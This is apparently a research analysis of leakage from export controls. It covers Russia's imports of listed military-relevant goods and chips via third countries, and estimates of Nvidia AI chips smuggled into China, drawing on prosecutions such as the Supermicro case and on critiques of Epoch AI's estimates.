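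The Russian records are probably more accurate for 2023. A Hong Kong trader who reported a sale to Russia risked American sanctions, while the Russian importer had little reason to hide it from Russian customs. KSE's October edition found that Hong Kong's recorded exports of listed goods to Russia had more than halved since the invasion, while the estimated flow may have roughly doubled. For goods in Tiers 1, 2 and 3.A, the transaction records implied three to four times as much trade as Hong Kong reported. KSE put the total gap at $5 billion to $6 billion for Hong Kong and $6 billion to $7 billion for China.

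In the April tracker, Hong Kong's chip exports seemed too small to replace even the lost Dutch supply, suggesting that Russia could not easily buy Western products there. The October estimates overturn that account. Tier 1 was the only category in which estimated imports had consistently exceeded pre-war levels.

| Estimate | Records | Goods | Period | Change from before the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
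| KSE Institute, 2024 | Russian customs | Battlefield goods | Most of 2023 | Down about 10% |
| FREE Network's summary | Not specified | High-priority goods | 2023 | Down 2%, to $12.5 billion |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock, April 2026 | Exporters' statistics | All 50 codes | From 2022 | Down by more than half |
| KSE, October 2026 | Both combined | All 50 codes | 2023 | Level or higher |
| Kossek and Stewart | Exporters' statistics | Tier 1 | 2022–23 | Down by half to two-thirds |
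| Kossek and Stewart | Russian customs | Tier 1 | Early to mid-2023 | Up, to about $200 million a month |

All the changes are in dollars.

Different product lists and time periods explain a smaller part of the difference. The 2024 report came out before the European Commission published its February 2024 version of the list, so its battlefield goods may not match today's 50 codes exactly. It also counted a broader set of "critical components", whose imports were down by about 29%. It covered only 2023, when imports had recovered from the first shock and the United States had not yet threatened foreign banks.

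The fall in 2024 is harder to judge because both kinds of record were becoming less reliable. Exporters had more reason to hide their sales, and the Russian transaction data had gaps. The Insider's *Covering their trail* found that Russian customs data for 2025 left out about 180 categories of high-tech goods that earlier data had included. The decline may therefore be partly real and partly a result of missing records. The combined estimate could also be too high, because some Russian records list a shipment under the seller's country and others under the country it left from. Adding them to another country's export figures could count the same shipment twice.

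These figures are not leakage rates, because they include goods that the coalition never controlled. If coalition companies accounted for 40% of the $12.5 billion in 2023, about $5 billion of their goods reached Russia. Russia bought more than half of its listed goods directly from coalition countries before the war, according to exporters' statistics, or more than $6.4 billion a year on the same total. The leak in 2023 was therefore at most about 78% of pre-control trade in dollars. This figure is rough and mixes sources, and some of the $5 billion may have been legal. For chips alone, the Russian records imply a rate well above 100%.

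Estimates of China's share vary for similar reasons, but all of them rank China as the largest supplier. KSE lowered its figure from over 75% to between 50% and 70%, depending on the month. It did so because Hong Kong, which it counts separately, accounts for almost half of the missing trade but only a small part of the recorded trade. Bloomberg estimated that China now supplies 90% of Russia's sanctioned technology, according to The Moscow Times (2026). *China's Support for Russia* (Deryugina and Shepotylo, 2026) reports that about 58% of all Russian imports came from China in early 2026.

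### The warning to India's banks

Banks are much harder to replace than Hong Kong trading companies, so they are an attractive target for secondary sanctions. These punish companies in third countries for dealing with the sanctioned country. In December 2023 an American executive order authorised such sanctions against foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's arms industry. A large bank may earn very little from a Russian chip importer but could lose access to the dollar system for serving it.

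India is the clearest example of this threat at work. In an average month of 2023, it exported $1 million to $10 million of Tier 3.A goods to Russia, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. The figure reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, second only to China. In July 2024 Wally Adeyemo, the US deputy treasury secretary, reportedly sent India's banking association a letter with a thinly veiled threat against banks that financed such trade. By September the figure had fallen to $7 million.

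S&P Global (2024), which also uses exporters' statistics, shows the same surge. India supplied 17.2% of Russia's listed imports in the summer of 2024, and its shipments were up 557% on a year earlier. Over the same period, shipments from mainland China fell by 28% and those from Hong Kong by half. These percentages and S&P's quarterly total of $1.44 billion imply that India sold about $210 million more than a year before, while China and Hong Kong together sold about $480 million less. One plausible explanation is that Chinese banks had become nervous after the December order and Russian buyers turned to India for some of what they could no longer get. But some of Hong Kong's fall was probably a drop in reporting rather than in shipments.

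The letter was very likely the main cause of the 95% fall in India's trade in these goods, since few other events could cut it so much in a month. The trade peaked in August, after the letter, but many of those goods were probably already on order. Risinger and Hilgenstock attribute part of the fall to Russian and Indian efforts to balance a trade that had grown very quickly.

It is less clear what happened to the goods afterwards. An exporter that fears for its bank account can stop selling, or it can keep selling under a different customs code or through another country. India's statistics would look the same either way. In July 2026 the Ukrainian news site BlackSeaNews (2026) relayed a Politico report that Russian defence and security companies may be using Indian supply chains to import thousands of European-made products.

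Risinger and Hilgenstock report that American officials gave similar warnings in Central Asia, with similar results. Turkey's recorded exports of listed goods in 2024 were also about 85% below their February 2023 peak. China has been harder to influence. According to Deryugina and Shepotylo, Chinese exports to Russia dipped in the spring of 2022 while companies waited to see how the West would respond, then grew again when secondary sanctions did not follow. The threat against banks seems to work best on countries that supply a modest share of the trade and have alternatives to it, and least well on China, the largest supplier.

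### What Russia pays

Studies have found that Russia now pays far more for export-controlled goods. Chinese prices for such goods sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold to other countries, according to work by Korhonen and Simola at the Bank of Finland reported in The Moscow Times (2025). Turkish exporters charged Russia 25% to 55% more than other customers for sanctioned goods (Ma, 2025).

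These results are compatible with the KSE Institute's finding that Russia paid China about 300% more than other buyers did in 2025. The Bank of Finland measured how much prices had risen since 2021, while KSE measured the whole 2025 premium, including the part Russia was already paying in 2021. If Russia was paying a little over twice the normal price in 2021, an increase of the size the Bank of Finland found would bring it to about four times the normal price, a premium of 300%. The match is approximate because the two studies average different products in different ways.

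In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) compared the prices Russia paid for the same product from the same country before and after the invasion. Prices had risen by 13% on average, but by 122% for goods on the priority list. Freight and insurance explained a little of the average increase. Switching to new suppliers did not explain it, because the new suppliers were cheaper. Before the war, goods from the sanctioning countries had cost 78% more than goods from elsewhere. Emlinger and Lefebvre concluded that the increase came mostly from exporters raising their profit margins, knowing that Russia had few other sellers. They also suspected that the cheaper suppliers were selling Russia worse goods.

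The same study found that sellers in other countries had fully replaced the lost Western supply for 73% of priority products. Whether this means the embargo failed depends on how replacement is measured. Emlinger and Lefebvre describe it in terms of volumes, but their examples are in dollars, and they conclude that Russia raised the dollar value of its imports through larger volumes, higher prices or both. If prices rose by 122%, a product whose dollar imports had fully recovered would have recovered only 45% of its quantity. Russia's dollar imports of tapered roller bearings, one of their two examples, grew after the invasion, but Ma reports that the Chinese price of these bearings nearly quadrupled.

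Chips follow the same pattern, with Russia probably getting about as many as before, or slightly fewer, for roughly twice the money. Atradius, a credit insurer, cites the KSE Institute's finding that in 2023 Russia was paying 2.2 times the 2021 price for Analog Devices parts and 2.6 times for Texas Instruments parts. At those prices, the $200 million a month that Russia was spending on Tier 1 goods would buy what $77 million to $91 million had bought in 2021, which is within the normal prewar range. Two brands can't represent the whole market, but Kossek and Stewart also found that the weight of Russia's chip imports had fallen slightly while their value rose.

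The price premium does not always rise with enforcement, however. Risinger and Hilgenstock saw no immediate jump after the December 2023 order against banks, and in their July 2026 edition they reported that the premium over world prices had recently fallen. Across all suppliers, Russia seemed to be paying less than the world price for Tier 2 goods. This may only mean that it was buying simpler items under the same customs codes, since Risinger and Hilgenstock's average gives the most weight to cheap goods sold in large numbers.

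### Whether the controls failed

Those who think the controls failed can point to chips, the coalition's highest priority. By KSE's latest estimate, Russia has consistently spent more on them than before the war. Direct sales from the coalition have almost disappeared, as Ito (2026) confirms for the EU in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, but this matters little if the same goods arrive through Hong Kong. Deryugina and Shepotylo write that Russia's arms industry has been more resilient than most analysts expected in 2022, largely thanks to China. *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia* (Funke and Wende, 2025) bases its conclusion on a trade model that includes loopholes and the countermeasures against them. Such a model can test whether leaks could undo the sanctions, but its results depend on how large the modellers assume the leaks to be.

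Defenders of the controls compare Russia's imports with what it would have bought without them. A country that is expanding its arms production needs far more chips than it did in peacetime, so importing the pre-war quantity leaves a shortage. Egorov and colleagues found a 27% fall in total imports of sanctioned products, which comes closest to measuring this shortfall. Imports of the banned goods from the banning countries had fallen by 55%, and rerouting made up for about half of the loss. The study covered thousands of sanctioned products, though, so it does not show how large the shortfall in chips was.

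Egorov and colleagues also measured the damage to Russian companies. Those that had relied on imports that were later sanctioned lost 14% of their revenue compared with similar companies that had not, and the loss was as large in 2023 as in 2022. Companies in science and technology lost about 20%. Companies that had done military work also declined, and the value of the affected companies' government contracts fell by 31%. Competitors did not make up for the lost output.

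This is the best evidence that the controls hurt production, but it does not show how many weapons Russia failed to build. Because the study compares companies, it would not detect a surge in military spending that benefited all of them. The state could also have protected its most important weapons programmes while the rest of the industry faced shortages.

Russia could probably keep its missile factories supplied fairly easily, at least with simple chips. An attack like the one in July 2026, repeated every night for a month, would use about a million foreign components. At the $1.72 per chip that the Shenzhen company charged, they would cost $1.8 million, or about 1% of Russia's monthly spending on Tier 1 imports in 2023. Even at ten times that price, they would take up only 9%. Doubling the price of a two-dollar chip would add very little to the cost of a missile. Russia also builds other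 weapons, and some drone and missile parts cost much more than these chips, but a control would have to stop most of the chip trade before the missile factories ran out.

The controls have mostly raised the price Russia pays for chips, while causing shortages of many other goods. The price increase has been larger for machine tools, which cost much more than chips. Russia used to buy nearly all of its computer-controlled machine tools from coalition countries, and for a while it kept doing so. In the first ten months of 2023 it imported $292 million of them from its main Western suppliers, 33% more than before the sanctions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. More than 82% came from Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Russia then turned to Chinese machines, and by 2025 it was paying about four times what China's other customers paid. Machine tools are the only tier in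 which exporters' statistics show growth in Russian imports since the controls began. KSE's October estimate does not show these imports consistently above the pre-war level, but a factory can use a machine tool for years after buying it.

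## AI chips: diverting servers after a legal sale

Prosecutors and reporters have alleged that more than 150,000 AI chips went to China illegally or disappeared on the way, although the chips are expensive and come from few sellers, which should make them easy to track. An Nvidia H100, the best-known AI chip, costs about $25,000, more than 14,000 times what the Shenzhen company charged for each chip it sent to Russia. Manufacturers usually build eight of these chips into a server, and only a few companies make those servers.

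### Which chips China could buy, and when

The October 2022 rule stopped Nvidia from selling China its two best AI chips, the A100 and the newer H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips, but the October 2023 revision covered those too. Its next model for China, the H20, was much slower. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth before April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence. The US lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

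According to Epoch AI, the American rules had loosened again on paper by April 2026, though it was uncertain how many more chips China would legally get as a result. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned from sale to China, and in August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors still described one of them, the B300, as banned. The latest change, in November 2026, concerns third countries and remote access. As of December 2026, American policy seems looser than in spring 2025 about what China may buy directly, but stricter about the countries through which smugglers bring in the chips it may not.

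These changes affect what counts as leakage. An H20 that reached China in March 2025 was a legal import, but one that arrived without a licence two months later counted as leakage. If smuggling turns out to have fallen in 2026, this may be partly because looser rules made some of the trade legal.

### From Nvidia to a Chinese user

Nvidia sells chips to server makers such as Dell, Asus and Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). A server maker sells finished machines to a company in Southeast Asia, which says it will use them itself. That company may be a front, or it may be a real cloud business that keeps some of the machines. A broker then arranges for a freight company to repack the rest and send them, often through Hong Kong, to a reseller in China. The reseller sells them to an internet company, a university or an army unit.

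The last part of the route is conducted openly because the sale is legal in China. Resellers advertise online, and public bodies sometimes publish their purchases. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, reviewed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found notices, published through official channels, that named banned Nvidia chips. The suppliers formed a network of 374 companies. Costello concluded that the controls had caused friction and shortages but had not cut off the military.

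Nvidia and the server makers check large orders, but an inspection only shows where a server is on the day of the visit. According to a Taiwanese prosecutors' document, anyone buying more than eight high-end AI servers must accept a visit from company staff. One $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia. Epoch AI counts that order as smuggled, and its count leaves out attempts known to have failed.

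### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to send servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the company's board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom the indictment calls a "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

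The alleged scheme began around October 2023 and used a Southeast Asian buyer that prosecutors call Company-1. Most of the servers were assembled in the United States, and Supermicro shipped them to its plants in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China, according to CFO Dive's account of the charges.

The US Department of Justice put Company-1's purchases of servers from Supermicro at about $2.5 billion between 2024 and 2025. Press reports often give this figure as the value of the servers diverted. The department's separate figure for servers that went to China is at least $510 million, which covers only late April to mid-May 2025. The indictment also alleges that most of what Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. Together, these allegations imply that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted,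 but prosecutors have given specific dates for only about a fifth of the total.

That fifth left in about three weeks, shortly after the H20 licence rule. The rule may have made Chinese buyers more desperate, but Blackwell servers were also becoming available at the time, and by Epoch AI's reading of the indictment, the people in the scheme moved quickly to ship them.

Dummy servers helped to hide the missing ones from inspectors. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows Sun and another man loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the dummies. An officer who only counted the boxes and read the labels would not have noticed the substitution. In December 2025 Sun allegedly gave false answers to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect servers that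 were already in China.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts covering export violations, smuggling, fraud against the United States and obstruction of justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). This is the only conviction in the case. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Patel reports that the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. A guilty plea to conspiracy is strong evidence that servers went to China, but it does not by itself establish how many.

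### Megaspeed and the missing chips

Reporters have found that chips are missing in the Megaspeed case, but nobody has publicly shown that they are in China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing, grew out of a Chinese gaming business and became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. Bloomberg reported in late 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth $4.6 billion. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found servers with about 86,000 of them, which left about 50,000, or 37%, unaccounted for.

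Nvidia said the rest were in warehouses. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be, and a month later that it had visited more warehouses holding the missing hardware, without giving a number. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises several findings that Bloomberg published a year later, which made this harder to accept. Nvidia had named eight data centre operators that it had visited, but two of them said they held no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia had also given US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed bought through server makers that was 50,000 too low. The original gap was also 50,000, but it measured something else.

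Nvidia's ban on sales to Megaspeed seems to have leaked. Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to the company in June 2025 and has since sent only parts and replacement components, with the Commerce Department's permission. But Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, worth about $787 million, which seems too many to be spare parts. The chips may have come from a server maker filling an older order, which would mean that Nvidia's ban did not bind its partners.

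The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) describes an investigation that Commerce opened in 2024 and that has since become criminal, but announces no charges against Megaspeed. Since February 2025, Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations in the company's server purchases. In November 2026, Malaysia began looking into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had re-exported hardware, and Megaspeed announced an audit of its stock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

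Megaspeed's ownership is also unclear. C4ADS (2026) traced a network of owners who may have ties to China. Such ties would make diversion more plausible, but they aren't evidence that chips moved, because a Chinese-owned company can lawfully run a data centre in Malaysia.

### Charges and convictions

Most of the other cases also remain accusations. In November 2026 the Justice Department counted 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Agents arrested one of the newest defendants, a Californian named Greg Lui, on 1 October. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) values his alleged shipments at more than $300 million. In Singapore, police have charged five people and six companies. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports that two of the companies allegedly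 obtained 917 servers from a local firm, Aperia, in 41 transactions. At eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 in total.

Taiwan's case is unusual because prosecutors counted the servers that never left as well as those that reached China. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers with B300 chips reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, eight through Japan and Hong Kong, and 16 directly. Another 56 never left Taiwan. The ring therefore got 57% of its 130 servers to China, but this rate is weak evidence about rings that nobody has caught. The nine people charged include an Nvidia manager who allegedly authorised the release of the chips.

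| Case | Alleged quantity | Legal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion sold to Company-1, at least $510 million of it sent to China in three weeks | Sun has pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips missing | Three countries are investigating; the United States has announced no charges |
| Lui | More than $300 million of servers | One person charged |
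| Aperia and others, Singapore | 917 servers in the latest charges | Five people and six companies charged |
| Taiwan | 74 servers reached China | Nine people charged |
| Hao Global, Houston | 1,776 H100-equivalents | The company and its owner have pleaded guilty |

Of these cases, Hao Global, part of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, has the best-supported quantity because Epoch AI takes it from the plea agreement. That quantity is very small. The known leak would be a few thousand chips if it included only quantities from guilty pleas.

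### Nvidia's denials

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, previously said that Nvidia's chips were not being smuggled to China and that the country was not using American chips to train its weapons, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

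Huang's defence is now that Nvidia did not know about the diversion. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation, so what Nvidia believed matters a great deal.

The timing casts some doubt on the defence. Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. Huang told senators that the decision followed inspections in which Megaspeed seemed reluctant to let Nvidia look at some of the boxes. Yet five months later Nvidia assured Bloomberg that all the hardware was in place. Nvidia may have confirmed this in between, but it has not published a count that would show it. Huang also has a personal reason to think well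 of Megaspeed, because he has admitted an affair with Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time of the inspections.

The evidence has therefore disproved the general denial, and WireScreen's records make the claim about Chinese military use hard to defend. The narrower claim about Megaspeed is still unresolved. Huang's admission doesn't improve the estimates of how much leaked, because he gave no number.

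### Taking Epoch AI's estimate apart

Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026, putting the leak at 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, which Epoch AI measures in 8-bit calculations per second. A B200, the most popular Blackwell chip on the black market in mid-2025, counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

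Epoch AI's estimate starts with 12 cases from indictments and press reports, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up 89% of that. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips did. Using the midpoint of each range roughly reproduces the calculation.

| Case | Alleged H100-equivalents | After discount |
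|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 56,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | about 190,000 |

Epoch AI then adjusts for false or exaggerated reports, with a median accuracy of 80%, and for undetected smuggling, with a median detection rate of about 25%. Applying these medians to the 190,000 from known cases gives 190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or about 610,000. Epoch AI's simulation gave a median of 530,000 for this part of the estimate. The 15% difference is small for a quantity this uncertain, and probably arises because the simulation also discounts some of the smaller cases and draws from skewed ranges instead of using midpoints.

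The hand calculation makes it easy to see which assumptions matter.

| Assumption changed | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| None | 610,000 |
| Only the $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China | 370,000 |
| No Megaspeed chips reached China | 430,000 |
| All the missing Megaspeed chips reached China | 790,000 |
| Detection rate of 10% | 1.5 million |
| Detection rate of 60% | 250,000 |
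| Detection rate of 80% | 190,000 |

Uncertainty in the detection rate alone produces a range of 190,000 to 1.5 million, nearly the same as the 180,000 to 1.6 million that Epoch AI gives for its whole diversion estimate. Epoch AI is also inconsistent about this rate, giving a 90% interval of 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note.

A single detection rate is also hard to believe for large rings. If investigators find only a quarter of them, there should be about six more operations of similar size to Supermicro and Megaspeed that nobody has reported, even though Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in the region. If investigators instead find 60% of the volume in large rings and only 10% in small ones, the total is about 455,000, with about 215,000 from large rings and 240,000 from small ones. These rates are guesses too, but they suggest that the median is more likely to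 be too high than too low.

On the other hand, new cases keep appearing. Lui's case was not public when Epoch AI compiled its list, and at an alleged $300 million it would have ranked third. Some of his shipments may be from 2026, but a case of that size could evidently stay out of the news for some time.

The second half of the estimate uses the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells. Its median is 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged the two halves, giving more weight to the diversion side, but the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the higher of the two medians. Both ranges have long upper tails, so averaging random draws from them raises the median. Averaging also makes the interval too narrow, because the two halves share some evidence.

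Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the real total exceeds 300,000. That seems too strong, because its combined interval starts at 290,000 and its diversion interval at 180,000. A total below 300,000 is unlikely but not absurd. It would require most smuggling to have been discovered already and much of the Megaspeed hardware to be in Malaysian warehouses.

### The leak as a share of China's computing and the world's

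Epoch AI finds that the alleged 282,000 is about a quarter of what China obtained through legal imports and domestic production, which implies a lawful supply of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The median leak was about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world stock of about 22 million. The table applies these denominators to the whole interval through the end of 2025.

| Estimate | Smuggled | Share of China's total computing | Share of world stock |
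|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 19% | 1.3% |
| Median | 660,000 | 35% | 3% |
| High | 1.6 million | 57% | 7% |

China's total here means lawful supply plus smuggled chips. It leaves out the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Why three estimates agree

Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated leakage for 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, used their figure to estimate leakage for 2025. Epoch AI compared these estimates with its own.

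| Period | Measure | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Chips | 136,000 (Grunewald and Fist) | 169,000 |
| 2024 | H100-equivalents | 103,000 (Grunewald and Fist) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | Chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| 2025 | H100-equivalents | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Both years | Chips | 378,000 (sum) | 466,000 |
| Both years | H100-equivalents | 452,000 (sum) | 663,000 |

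Epoch AI's total is 23% higher in chips and 47% higher in H100-equivalents. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumed a different mix of models. For 2024 it assumed more H100s and H200s (an improved H100) and fewer of the older A100s, and for 2025 it assumed that about half the smuggled chips were Blackwells. The Supermicro indictment and press reports both support a large Blackwell share, so Epoch AI's mix is probably more accurate for 2025.

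Grunewald and Fist simulated two ways of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy modest quantities from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy large quantities directly from server makers, and re-export some of them. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. At the median, smuggled chips made up 10% of the computing power for training AI models that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. For running models, the median was 6%. These shares are far below Epoch AI's 35%, but that figure covers all the computing power China had by the end of 2025, after a year of much heavier smuggling, rather than only what it acquired in 2024.

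The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's number, and Epoch AI used their method for counting sellers and their likely range of sales per seller. If Grunewald and Fist overestimated what a typical seller handles, all three estimates are too high. Epoch AI's list of diversion cases is the only substantial new evidence among the three, and most of that evidence comes from two cases.

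In September 2026, C4ADS counted only the chips it could find in documents. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The contracts bundled them with many other products. C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

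Those shipments contained roughly 430 chips, assuming the price of about $31,000 a chip that Epoch AI's figures imply for the Supermicro servers. Adding the university purchases brings the total to fewer than 500, or about 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Its documents are stronger evidence that particular chips reached particular buyers than a broker's boast is, but they are close to useless for measuring the size of the trade.

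### What smuggled chips cost

The best-documented prices are from 2024. In the $120 million order for the appliance company, 2,400 H100s cost $50,000 each. Epoch AI's list includes two other deals, at about $48,000 and $52,000 per chip. The three prices are close enough to suggest a fairly settled market.

In several cases, Epoch AI values a legally sold H100 at $25,000, so a $50,000 chip carries a premium of 100%, the top of Epoch AI's general range of 50% to 100%. For the deal at $48,000 per chip, it uses a legal price of $37,500, probably because that includes the chip's share of the server, and this gives a premium of 28%. The $120 million order was also for servers, so about 30% seems a fairer estimate of the premium in 2024.

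Fewer prices are available for later sales. The universities in C4ADS's records paid an average of about $30,000 a chip in late 2025 and early 2026, but the models they bought are unknown, so nobody can calculate a premium. The Financial Times found that sellers moved more than $1 billion of banned chips in China during the H20 restriction, from April to July 2025. Some of those chips may have been in the servers from the Supermicro case.

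Buyers paid smugglers' prices partly because the legal alternative was expensive for its computing power. China's $18 billion of H20s provided about 220,000 H100-equivalents at roughly $82,000 each, so in 2024 a Chinese company could get more raw computing for its money from a smuggler charging $50,000 a chip than from Nvidia. This comparison understates the H20's value because it ignores the chip's fast memory and warranty. But for a company that mainly wanted to train large models, the smuggled chip was probably the better buy even at twice the maker's price. The B300 servers in the Taiwanese case suggest that smugglers have since been moving to newer chips that China can't buy legally.

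## The leakage rates compared

The leakage rates in the four episodes range from about a third to nearly all, but each has a different denominator. The table gives the best-documented figures. Diamonds have two rows because the ban on UNITA's stones and the Central African suspension left different kinds of records.

| Good | Period | Quantity leaked | Denominator | Rate | Method | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
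| UNITA's diamonds | 2000 | At least $100 million | Attempts to smuggle | Close to 100% | UN monitors' search for seizures | States may not have reported every seizure |
| Central African diamonds | 2018 | About 318,000 carats | Output of 330,000 carats | 97% | Satellite estimate of output minus legal exports | Counts stones kept at home as smuggled |
| Western technology for Soviet weapons | 1976–80 | More than 3,500 requests met | About 7,000 requests | About 50% | Soviet internal reports | Includes spying and public documents |
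| Coalition goods on the common high priority list | 2023 | About $5 billion | More than $6.4 billion a year before the war | At most 78% | Customs records | Dollars hide the rise in prices |
| AI chips | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | China's total computing, about 1.9 million | 35% | Known cases and counts of sellers | Depends on a guessed detection rate |

### Converting to one measure

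The fairest common measure of leakage from a ban on selling is the amount that still got through as a share of what buyers would have bought without the ban. For a ban on buying diamonds, the nearest equivalent is the share of output that still reached a buyer.

The Central African rate needs no conversion. It is 94% to 97%, depending on the estimate of output, although some of that smuggling predated the ban. UNITA's rate stays close to 100% if it tried to sell everything it mined, which is doubtful because it also had a stockpile.

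Converting the Soviet figure to a leakage rate requires assuming that the Soviet Union would have bought everything it requested on an open market. The 50% is an upper limit because it includes theft and public documents. The intelligence services met 60% to 70% of the satisfied requests. If they did so entirely through theft and public documents, and the other satisfied requests were all met by smuggling, the rate would be 15% to 20%.

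The Russian figure needs correcting for prices and demand. Prices for goods on the priority list rose by 122%, so trade at 78% of its pre-war dollar value was about 35% of the pre-war quantity. Russia was also expanding its arms production, and if it wanted twice as much as before, the leakage rate drops to about 18%.

Russia kept up its imports of chips better than its imports of the listed goods as a whole. Its monthly spending on chips in 2023 was worth $77 million to $91 million at 2021 prices. After subtracting a tenth for Chinese brands, that is about 70% to 80% of the pre-war quantity, assuming a typical pre-war month of $100 million. If demand had doubled, Russia would have been getting 35% to 40% of the chips it wanted.

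### What China would have bought

The best guide to how many AI chips China would have bought without export controls is its earlier share of Nvidia's sales. In November 2023 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that China and other affected countries had consistently provided about 20% to 25% of data centre revenue, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. The other countries included Vietnam and some in the Middle East, so China's own share was somewhat lower. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data puts it at 19% while the H800 was legal and about 13% while the H20 was. Between those periods, just after the October 2023 rules, it was a "mid-single-digit percentage", according to Fortune (2024). The first American rule dates from October 2022, so none of these is a true pre-control share.

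The rates also depend on the world's stock of AI chips, which is about 22 million H100-equivalents going by Epoch AI's 3%. Two other Epoch AI sources imply about 20 million. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world total, and the *Changelog* (2026) records a later correction of about 1 million, or 5% of the total. Using 20 million would raise every rate below by a tenth.

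| China's assumed share of world stock | What China would have had | Leak as a share of that, at the median | Same, across Epoch AI's interval | Median leak as a share of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 million | 30% | 13% to 73% | 66% |
| 15% | 3.3 million | 20% | 9% to 48% | 31% |
| 20% | 4.4 million | 15% | 7% to 36% | 21% |
| 25% | 5.5 million | 12% | 5% to 29% | 15% |

The shortfall is what China would have had without export controls, minus the 1.2 million H100-equivalents it got lawfully from imports and its own factories. Dividing by the shortfall better shows how much of it smugglers filled, but the result is more sensitive to the assumed share.

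The 15% row seems the most reasonable. A fifth of Nvidia's sales is less than a fifth of the world's stock, because the stock includes nearly 4 million H100-equivalents of Google's own chips, which Google kept. A fifth of the other 18 million is 3.6 million, or 16% of the total. Keeping up a 20% share would also have cost Chinese companies about $59 billion between February 2023 and October 2025, based on Nvidia's reported revenue. They might not have had that much to spend, since China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But China still accounted for 13% of Nvidia's sales when it could buy only the much slower H20, so it would presumably have bought more of the better chips.

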